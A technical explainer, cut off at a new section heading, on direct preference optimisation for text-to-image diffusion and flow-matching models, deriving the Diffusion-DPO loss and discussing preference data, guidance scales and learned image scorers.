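# Direct preference optimisation for text-to-image diffusion models, and the learned scorers used to judge it

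## Diffusion models, image preferences and reward models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model on records of which of two outputs people preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Later that year, Wallace and colleagues adapted it to text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion and called their version Diffusion-DPO. Researchers usually judge the results with scorers, such as the commonly used PickScore and HPS. A scorer is a learned model that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number meant to predict human preference. In some versions of DPO, a scorer also chooses the preferred image in each training pair.

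### Training and sampling

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training loop in essentially the form that Stable Diffusion uses. Each pass takes an image $x_0$ from the training set, draws a timestep $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image, and mixes the two:

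$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

A fixed schedule sets $\bar\alpha_t$, which starts close to 1 (nearly all image) and ends close to 0 (nearly all noise). Under Ho and colleagues' schedule the mixture at step 500 is about 0.28 times the image plus 0.96 times the noise, so for half of the timesteps the network works on pictures that a person could barely make out. The network receives the mixture, the timestep and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt $c$. It outputs a guess at the noise, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to shrink the denoising error, the squared difference between the noise that went in and the noise the network predicts:

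$$\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\right\|^2$$

Ho and colleagues showed that a standard bound on the likelihood of the training images breaks down into denoising errors at the different timesteps, each with its own weight. They then dropped the weights because the unweighted version made better pictures. This lowered their Fréchet inception distance (FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, lower being closer) from 13.51 to 3.17 on a benchmark of small images. DPO in its original form needs the probability that a model assigns to an output. That probability is intractable for a diffusion model, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear-DPO*, and Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead.

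Generation reverses the noising process. The sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise present, subtracts a scaled portion of that prediction, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches step 1. Ho and colleagues used all 1,000 steps, while later samplers use far fewer, often around 50.

Doing this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, moved the process into the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that encodes a picture as a small grid of numbers and can decode the grid back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5), the autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. A 512×512 colour image becomes a 64×64 grid with four numbers per cell, which is 1/48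 as many numbers as the original. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network uses through cross-attention layers that let each region of the picture draw on each part of the prompt.

SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) has a denoising network of 2.6 billion parameters, up from 860 million in its predecessor. It also has a second text encoder and was trained to generate images of about 1024×1024 pixels. Most published work on DPO for images uses SDXL, its predecessor or both.

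Newer generators have largely moved to flow matching. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the version behind Stable Diffusion 3. The mixture lies on a straight line between image and noise, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity along that line, $\epsilon - x_0$, instead of the noise. Training still minimises a squared error, and the predicted noise can be recovered as $x_t$ plus $(1-t)$ times the predicted velocity. Li and colleagues use this similarity to write a single DPO objective for diffusion and flow-matching models.

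### Classifier-free guidance

Hardly anyone samples from these models as training leaves them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to strengthen the hold of the prompt at generation time, and it has become routine. During training they blank out the prompt at random for a fraction of the examples (10% in the case of SD 1.5), so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each sampling step the network then makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

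$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

The bracket is the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, and the guidance scale $\omega$ multiplies it. At $\omega = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 it goes past that prediction in the direction of the prompt. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$, so $w = \omega - 1$, which matters when comparing settings across papers.

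Raising the guidance scale brings the picture closer to the prompt and, up to a point, usually makes it look better. It also reduces variety, because samples concentrate in the region that most strongly fits the prompt. At high settings, colours become oversaturated and unrealistic artifacts appear. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat and Hilliges, 2024) illustrates this with SDXL at a scale of 15, whereas *Guidance Matters* (2026), a study of guidance methods and how people evaluate them, takes 5.5 as SDXL's normal setting. Newer models also have this problem, and *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) addresses it in Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 3.5. Because the guidance scale can change a picture this much without retraining, comparing a tuned model with its original means little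 unless both use suitable scales.

### Why matching web images is not enough

The denoising error measures how well the network has learned the images in the training set, in the proportions in which they occur, but not whether people like the images it generates. If one in ten training photographs with the caption "a dog on a beach" is blurred, a perfectly trained model will produce a blurred dog one time in ten. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar point about language models, arguing that a coding assistant should be able to recognise the programming mistakes common in its training data without reproducing them at the same rate.

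*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch with human preferences to uncurated web images in the training data. *ImageReward* (2023), which introduced one of the early scorers, also notes that the text accompanying training images differs from the prompts that users type. Developers do filter the images. For example, the checkpoint from which SD 1.5 started had trained on images with an estimated aesthetics score above 5.0 and an estimated watermark probability below 0.5. The aesthetics score came from a learned predictor, so a kind of scorer had shaped the model before any preference tuning. Such filtering removes some bad examples, but the model still imitates whatever passes the filter.

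Podell and colleagues asked users to pick a favourite among the outputs of four models. Users chose SDXL with an optional refinement stage 48.4% of the time and SDXL without it 36.9%, compared with 7.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. But SDXL had a worse FID, a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, than either older model on 10,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. This shows that closeness to ordinary photographs is a poor guide to which pictures people will choose, and it gave researchers a reason to collect the choices themselves. It does not show that SDXL fits its own training data badly, because these models were not trained on COCO.

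### From choices to a reward

Such data consists of preference pairs, each with two images for the same prompt and a label marking the preferred image as the winner and the other as the loser. Pick-a-Pic v2, the training set that Kang and colleagues and many others use, contains about 900,000 pairs for about 58,000 distinct prompts. Pairs are more practical than ratings or demonstrations because a person can pick the better of two images even if they couldn't paint a good picture or say what a score of 7 means.

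To turn choices into a number per image, researchers generally assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each image $x$ a hidden score $r(c, x)$ for prompt $c$, and makes the probability that A beats B a function of the difference alone:

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,A) - r(c,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If image A has a score of 2 and image B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. A scorer in this setting is usually called a reward model, and fitting one means adjusting a network to make the observed winners as probable as possible. Each pair contributes a loss of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$, which is 0.31 when the winner's score is higher by 1 and 1.31 when it is lower by 1.

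Any method that uses the Bradley-Terry model inherits two of its properties. First, adding the same constant to the scores of all images for one prompt changes no probability. Comparisons between images for the same prompt therefore can't establish that a castle picture scoring 3 is better than a cat picture scoring 2 from a different prompt. Second, the model assumes that all images can be placed on a single scale of quality. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. If half the public prefers a photograph and the other half prefers a painting, the model gives both images the same score, just as it would if everyone chose at random.

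With a reward in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the generator to make images with the highest reward. The standard aim holds back from this by adding a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $p_\theta$ has moved from $p_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over images generated by $p_\theta$. It is zero when the two models agree, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of output it was trained on, and the penalty helps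 keep the generator in that region. The penalty also preserves variety, whereas maximising reward alone would drive the generator towards a single high-scoring answer.

The optimal solution multiplies each image's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For two images that the reference model produces equally often and whose rewards differ by 1, the optimal tuned model produces the higher-reward image about 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 148 times as often at $\beta = 0.2$. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the tuned model depend heavily on small differences in reward.

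The established way to pursue this aim, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is laborious. For language models, developers first fine-tune on good examples, then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they repeatedly generate new outputs, score them with the reward model and update the generator by reinforcement learning. DPO requires no separate reward model, no reinforcement learning and no generation during training. It inverts the solution above. Because the ideal model follows from the reward, the reward can be inferred from the ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the reference model's, and the preference pairs can train the generator directly. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, the reference model and $\beta$. Its drawback is that a model trained on a fixed set of pairs gets no feedback on the new kinds of image it begins to make during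 training.

### The scorer as judge and as training signal

Researchers who leave the reward model out of training may still use one to evaluate the tuned generator, because asking people each time is slow. Kang and colleagues, for instance, compare their tuned models with SD 1.5 by counting how often PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and two other automatic measures rate the tuned model's image higher. Scorers used this way are applied to finished images. In offline human-labelled DPO, where people supplied every label in a fixed set of pairs, they have no influence on how those images are generated.

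A scorer can instead supply the training signal. In scorer-labelled DPO, it chooses the winner in each pair, often from images the generator has just made. In direct reward maximisation, training raises the scorer's output without using pairs, either by reinforcement learning or by following the scorer's gradient. The early scorers were meant both to judge images and to train generators. *ImageReward* uses its model to select the best of several images and to provide feedback for fine-tuning. *Human Preference Score* (2023), the first HPS paper, reports that its score matches human choices better than older metrics do, then uses the score to adapt the generator.

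An error in a scorer has different effects when the scorer is used to judge models and when it is used to train them. Suppose a scorer overrates vivid colour. If it only judges models, it will rank some of them wrongly, but their images won't change. Training against it will make the images more vivid, because vivid images score higher, and past some point the score can keep rising while the images get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Kang and colleagues cite it as a frequent problem for methods that train against a reward model. If the same scorer is then used to judge the results, its error will also hide the damage, which only people or a scorer without that error can detect.

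## How direct preference optimisation is applied to a diffusion model

Diffusion-DPO starts from the objective set out above, which is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Exact algebra turns this objective into a loss on preference pairs. The loss contains the probability of a finished image, which is very hard to compute for a diffusion model, so the steps after that are approximations. Li and colleagues give the full derivation in the appendix to *Linear-DPO*, and the account below mostly follows their order.

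### From the objective to a loss on pairs

For a single prompt $c$, the objective is an average over images that the model in training generates:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c)}\left[r(c,x) - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right]$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}\right]$$

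The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one over all images. Dividing it by its total, $Z(c)=\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$, makes it one:

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)$$

In terms of $p^*$, the objective is $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}[p_\theta\,\|\,p^*] + \beta\log Z(c)$. Training cannot change the second term, and the divergence in the first reaches its minimum of zero when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum.

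Nobody can compute $p^*$ directly, because $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible image. DPO avoids the sum by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the scores of two images for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(c)$ appears once with each sign and cancels. Putting the model in training in place of $p^*$, and writing $x^w$ for the winner and $x^l$ for the loser, gives the DPO loss:

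$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

Each log ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, is an implicit reward. An image that the tuned model produces twice as often as the reference model has an implicit reward of $0.69\beta$, however common it was originally. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss as ordinary binary classification. The sigmoid gives the probability that the first of two images won, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the label. The classifier's only parameters are the generator's, so training can improve its predictions only by changing which images the generator tends to make.

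### The probability of a finished image

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model cannot compute the probability of a finished image this way, because it reaches the image through a series of noisier images, $x_T, x_{T-1},\dots,x_1$, and many different series can end in the same image. The image's probability is the integral of the probabilities of all the series that end in it.

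*Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) traces the difficulty to this integral over paths. The likelihood can also be computed by treating sampling as a deterministic differential equation and tracking how the flow stretches or compresses space. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) rejects this method for training because it requires heavy computation and because differentiating through a whole sampling run can make gradients vanish or explode.

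The probability of a single path is much easier to compute. It is the probability of the starting noise times a chain of Gaussian steps $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$, each of which the network specifies. Diffusion-DPO therefore restates the objective for paths. It gives a reward $R(c,x_{0:T})$ to the whole path and penalises the divergence between the two models' distributions over paths. This is a somewhat stricter penalty than before, since two models can make the same images by different routes but cannot make different images by the same routes. The algebra of the previous section then goes through unchanged, with paths in place of images, and $\log Z(c)$ cancels as before:

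$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}\right]\right)\right]$$

The dataset contains only the finished images, so the inner average is over the paths by which the tuned model could have arrived at each image, $p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)$. The averaged log ratio is already slightly different from the quantity in the DPO loss, which is the log ratio of the image's likelihoods under the two models. It is larger by the KL divergence between the two models' path distributions for that image.

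This loss also cannot be used for training as it stands, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* gives three reasons to look for a substitute. First, it is hard to draw paths that end at a given image, because the sampler runs from noise to image and cannot aim for a particular picture. Second, the parameters $\theta$ appear both in the quantity averaged and in the distribution that supplies the paths, which makes the gradient noisy. Third, each path has hundreds or thousands of steps, which two models would have to evaluate for two images.

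### Borrowing the noising process

Given a finished image, the mixing formula from ordinary diffusion training produces a noisy version at any timestep in one operation. Diffusion-DPO samples its paths from this noising process, using $q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$ in place of $p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)$. The two distributions would be identical if the model reversed the noising process perfectly. Real models do not, and nothing in preference training keeps the two distributions close.

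After the swap, the inner average has a familiar meaning. Averaging $\log p_\theta(x_{0:T})$ over noised versions of an image gives, up to a constant that both models share, the standard lower bound on the image's log-likelihood, the one that Ho and colleagues broke down into denoising errors. The implicit reward of an image is therefore $\beta$ times the difference between the tuned model's bound and the reference model's. Each bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by a gap, $\Delta_\theta$ or $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so

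$$\text{bound}_\theta - \text{bound}_{\text{ref}} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)} + \big(\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_\theta\big)$$

If training did not change the gap, the swap would be harmless. *GenPO++* (2026) proves the same decomposition for a reinforcement-learning method that trains flow-based control policies, and points out that an update can change the gap without changing the likelihood. The argument also applies to images because it does not rely on anything specific to control. The tuned and reference models are identical at the start of training, so the error is zero, but its gradient may not be.

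How much this matters in practice is less clear. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, argue that the swap introduces large estimation errors. They replace it with DDIM inversion, which runs a deterministic sampler backwards from a finished image to estimate the path the model would have taken. To test the swap more fairly, they also trained a version that, like Diffusion-DPO, uses one random timestep per pair. On SDXL its average PickScore was 0.228, against 0.227 for Diffusion-DPO, and on SD 1.5 both scored 0.212. Its CLIP score, a measure of how well an image fits its prompt, was 0.001 higher than Diffusion-DPO's on each model. Its aesthetics score was 6.11 against 6.05 on SDXL, and both scored 5.73 on SD 1.5. They take these results as support for their method, but differences this small seem to be better evidence that the swap does little harm, at least by these measures.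 This is especially so because inversion also changes the form of the loss, so the swap may not account for the whole difference.

### Moving the average outside

The loss still contains a sum over all timesteps inside the sigmoid. Both models start from the same pure noise, so the ratio of path probabilities reduces to a ratio for each denoising step:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

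A sum of $T$ terms equals $T$ times their average, so training could estimate it from one random timestep, if only the average stood outside the sigmoid. Jensen's inequality permits the move at a price. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, and for a convex function the value at the average is never more than the average of the values:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[u]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big]$$

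Suppose the rescaled contribution is 3 at half of the timesteps and −1 at the other half. The average is 1, for which the loss is 0.31. Averaging the losses instead gives 0.68, because the low loss at 3 does not offset the high loss at −1. The bound lies further above the loss when the contributions differ more between timesteps. Minimising the bound therefore encourages the model to favour the winner at each timestep separately, whereas the path loss can be low even when the model has the wrong preference at some timesteps, provided its preference for the winner is strong enough at others.

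People, meanwhile, compared finished images, and the loss applies their one label at every noise level. (SPO, another method in this family, brings in a learned preference model at each denoising step.)

Papers differ on the order of these steps. Li and colleagues' *Linear-DPO* and *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) swap in the noising process first and then apply Jensen's inequality. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* applies the inequality first, to the tuned model's own paths. The practical loss is much the same, but the order affects what can be claimed about it. In *Linear-DPO*, the final loss is an upper bound on the loss after the swap. The swap is an approximation that can err in either direction, so lowering the final loss does not guarantee a lower path loss.

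### From path steps to denoising errors

What remains inside the sigmoid is a comparison of single denoising steps. Once the image and its noisy version at step $t$ are fixed, the noising process gives an exact Gaussian distribution for the slightly cleaner picture at step $t-1$. Li and colleagues average the log ratio over that distribution, which turns it into a difference of two divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,p_\theta\big]$$

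This is positive when the tuned model's step is closer to the correct one than the reference model's step is. The derivation assumes that all three Gaussians have the same variance, $g^2(t)$ in every direction. The divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by $2g^2(t)$. The means differ only because the network's noise prediction differs from the noise that went in, so each divergence is a denoising error times a constant that depends on the timestep:

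$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,p_\theta\big] = \frac{g^2(t)}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise in the mixture at step $t$, written $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ earlier. To keep the final formula short, let $d^w$ be the change in the winner's denoising error from the reference model to the tuned model, and $d^l$ the same change for the loser:

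$$d^w = \|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t,t,c)\|^2$$

$$d^l = \|\epsilon^l-\epsilon_\theta(x^l_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^l-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t,t,c)\|^2$$

A negative value means that the tuned model denoises the image better than the reference model does. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\bar\beta\,(d^w - d^l)\big)\Big], \qquad \bar\beta = \beta\,T\,\lambda(t)$$

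with the average taken over preference pairs, timesteps and noise. The factor $\lambda(t)$ collects the constants from the divergence. The derivation says that it should vary with the timestep, but Kang and colleagues observe that earlier work treated it as constant. That is one more departure from the path loss, and it resembles Ho and colleagues' decision to drop the timestep weights from ordinary diffusion training. With $\lambda$ constant, $\bar\beta$ is a single number, the effective $\beta$. Kang and colleagues also read $-d$ as an implicit reward for one timestep, so that the loss widens the margin between the winner's reward and the loser's.

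### What the gradient does

The reference model is frozen, so its two errors contribute nothing to the gradient except through the sigmoid. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\bar\beta\,\sigma\big(\bar\beta(d^w-d^l)\big)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta\|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)\|^2 - \nabla_\theta\|\epsilon^l-\epsilon_\theta(x^l_t,t,c)\|^2\Big)\Big]$$

The first gradient in the large bracket is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gradient for the winner. The second is the SFT gradient for the loser with its sign reversed. Training therefore performs gradient descent on the winner's denoising error and gradient ascent on the loser's, and the sigmoid scales the update. This is why Li and colleagues call the method weighted supervised fine-tuning.

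At the first step $d^w$ and $d^l$ are both zero, so the sigmoid is 0.5 for every pair. It then falls towards zero for pairs on which the tuned model already favours the winner by a wide margin, and rises towards one for pairs on which it favours the loser, so most of the training signal comes from pairs that the model still gets wrong or has barely separated. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* ends its derivation with a simplified loss, a weighted $d^w - d^l$ without the sigmoid. Under this loss, every pair at a given timestep keeps the same weight throughout training, and nothing slows the growth of $d^l$.

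The effective $\beta$ appears in two places. Inside the sigmoid it sets how small a difference in error counts as a clear preference, and in front it multiplies the whole gradient. Li and colleagues' *Linear-DPO* attributes large, volatile updates to this second role, and says they force practitioners to use tiny learning rates and gradient clipping. This cannot be the full explanation, because Kang and colleagues trained Diffusion-DPO with AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant multiplier mostly cancels. AdamW does not remove the variation in weight from pair to pair, which a large effective $\beta$ inside the sigmoid makes sharper.

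### One training step

In code, the method adds little to ordinary diffusion training:

1. Draw a prompt, its winner and its loser from the dataset, and encode both images into the autoencoder's compressed space.
2. Draw one timestep $t$ uniformly from the $T$ available, and draw Gaussian noise.
3. Mix noise into both images at the level for step $t$.
4. Run the tuned model on both noisy images, with the prompt, and compute the two denoising errors.
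5. Run the frozen reference model on the same inputs, without tracking gradients, and compute its two errors.
6. Form $d^w$ and $d^l$, multiply their difference by $-\bar\beta$, and take minus the log-sigmoid.
7. Backpropagate through the tuned model and update its weights.

The step does not generate images or call a scorer. It needs four passes through the network, compared with one for SFT, and memory for a second copy of the model. The loss uses the plain prompted prediction, without classifier-free guidance. Kang and colleagues apply guidance only when they generate images for evaluation, at a scale of 7.5 for SD 1.5 and 5.0 for SDXL.

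Implementations differ in how they add noise in step 2. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the same noise to the winner and the loser, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* recommends this to reduce variance. Pham and colleagues write the loss with separate noise for each image. Both are valid because the derivation of the expected loss uses only one noise draw per image, but sharing the noise should remove some of the chance variation in $d^w - d^l$.

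The usual training set is Pick-a-Pic v2, which has 851,293 pairs after ties (12% of the total) are removed, according to Li and colleagues' *Inversion-DPO*. The usual number of timesteps is $T = 1{,}000$. *Linear-DPO* gives 2,500 as a typical effective $\beta$, while other papers quote 5,000. The two figures are compatible because the notation differs. *ColorFLUX* (2026), which applies the method to colourising old photographs, writes the loss with $\beta/2$ in front of the errors, and Fu and colleagues halve each squared error, so a $\beta$ of 5,000 in their notation is an effective 2,500 here.

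Kang and colleagues reproduced Diffusion-DPO with $\beta = 5{,}000$ and batches of 2,048 pairs, for 1,000 updates on SD 1.5 and 600 on SDXL. The SD 1.5 run makes about 2.4 passes through the data, so on average it samples two or three of the 1,000 possible timesteps for each pair.

Kang and colleagues give two different learning rates. Their main text gives $2.048\times10^{-8}$, but their appendix describes a base rate of $10^{-8}$ multiplied by the batch size, which is $2.048\times10^{-5}$, a thousand times higher. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check which rate the code applies before copying a figure of "about $10^{-8}$" from a paper. Whichever scale is correct, training is sensitive to the rate. When Kang and colleagues raised it from $10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-8}$, the model collapsed, and its average scorer win rate against untuned SD 1.5 fell from 69.4% to 24.4%. Cutting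 $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 left the average almost unchanged at 69.5%.

### A worked example

In an example with one pair at one timestep, the reference model's denoising error is 0.1002 for the winner and 0.1201 for the loser. After some training, the model's errors are 0.1000 and 0.1203, so $d^w = -0.0002$, $d^l = +0.0002$, and $d^w - d^l = -0.0004$. With an effective $\beta$ of 2,500, the argument of the sigmoid is $-2{,}500\times(-0.0004) = 1.0$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(1.0) = 0.313$, down from 0.693 at the start of training. The sigmoid weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-1.0) = 0.269$, down from 0.5.

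Tuning has changed each error by about 0.2%. As a result, the model now gives the correct winner a 73% chance when used as a classifier. The table shows the same calculation for other changes in error.

| Winner's error changes by | Loser's error changes by | Argument of the sigmoid | Loss | Sigmoid weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −0.0002 | +0.0002 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
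| −0.0006 | +0.0006 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| +0.0002 | −0.0002 | −1.0 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| +0.0001 | +0.0005 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |

In the third row, the errors differ from the reference model's by only about half a percent, yet the pair contributes almost nothing to training. This is how $\beta$ ties the tuned model to the reference, since a tiny departure is enough to make the loss small when $\bar\beta$ is large. With $\bar\beta = 500$, the errors in the second row would give an argument of 0.2 and a weight of 0.45, and training would still separate the pair almost as hard as at the start. The last row has the same loss as the second, even though the tuned model has become worse at denoising the winner, because the formula uses only the difference between the two changes.

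An effective $\beta$ of 2,500 looks very large next to the values used for language models, and *Linear-DPO* treats its size as a problem. Some of that size may come from how the error is calculated. The example averages each error over the numbers in the compressed image, which total 16,384 for SD 1.5. If it summed the squared differences instead, as the formulas do, the same $-0.0004$ would become about $-6.6$, and an effective $\beta$ of about 0.15 would produce the same loss.

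### The same derivation for flow matching

Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 predict a velocity, and their usual sampler follows it without adding randomness. The derivation then fails where it compares single steps, because a deterministic step puts all its probability on one outcome. If two models predict different outcomes, the KL divergence between them is infinite.

Li and colleagues repair this in *Linear-DPO* by changing the sampler. A random process can have the same distribution of pictures at every moment as the deterministic flow, provided that each step removes a little extra noise and then puts fresh noise back. In symbols, with time running backwards from noise at $t=1$ to the image at $t=0$:

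$$dx_t = \Big[v_t + \frac{g^2(t)}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_t\big)\Big]dt + g(t)\,d\bar w_t$$

The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_t$ is the noise that a given velocity implies, $g(t)$ sets how much fresh noise each step adds, and $d\bar w_t$ is the noise itself. Cut into discrete steps, this process has Gaussian transitions with equal variances, just as a diffusion model has, and everything from the previous sections applies. The distance between two means is now a multiple of the distance between two velocities. The final loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss with velocity errors $\|v-v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$ in place of denoising errors and a different timestep weight:

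$$\lambda(t) = \frac{1}{2g^2(t)}\left(1+\frac{g^2(t)(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2$$

The weight depends on $g(t)$, which can be chosen freely because the deterministic sampler has no such quantity. In practice, Li and colleagues again treat the weight as constant, so the random sampler justifies the form of the loss but does not affect its value.

A more direct derivation uses the fact that, on the straight line between image and noise, a model's noise error is $(1-t)$ times its velocity error. Substituting this into the Diffusion-DPO loss gives velocity errors with the weight $\beta(1-t)^2$, the form that *ColorFLUX* uses and credits to earlier work. A constant weight makes the noisiest timesteps count for far more in the preference loss than this one does. At $t=0.9$, where the picture is nearly all noise, $(1-t)^2$ is 0.01, so a difference in velocity error that would give a sigmoid argument of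 1.0 under a constant weight gives only 0.01.

Before *Linear-DPO*, *MotionFlux* (2025) had replaced noise errors with velocity errors in a model that generates human movement, and Fu and colleagues had noted that the same replacement works in their loss. *Linear-DPO* nonetheless describes earlier studies as confined to diffusion models. It contributes a derivation of the loss and a test on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In that test, the result of plain Diffusion-DPO depended heavily on the training data. The untuned model averaged 12.18 on HPSv3, a later version of the HPS scorer. Training on about 210,000 pairs of images from recent generators and real photographs raised the average to 12.84 in one of the paper's tables and 13.27 in another. Training on Pick-a-Pic v2, whose images come from older and weaker models, lowered it to 11.59.

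Developers of newer generators also use the velocity version, sometimes with extra loss terms. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a flow-matching image model tuned this way on human-labelled pairs, with two added terms for the tuned model's own errors on the winner and the loser. *MotionFlux* adds the ordinary flow-matching loss on the winner, to stop the winner's error from rising while the margin over the loser grows.

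## Faults found in the loss and the variants that address them

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the difference $d^w - d^l$, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at denoising both images. Suppose that training in the worked example raises the winner's error from 0.1002 to 0.1006 and the loser's from 0.1201 to 0.1209. Then $d^w = +0.0004$ and $d^l = +0.0008$, the argument of the sigmoid is 1.0, and the loss is 0.313, the same as when the winner's error fell to 0.1000.

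### A wider margin and a better image

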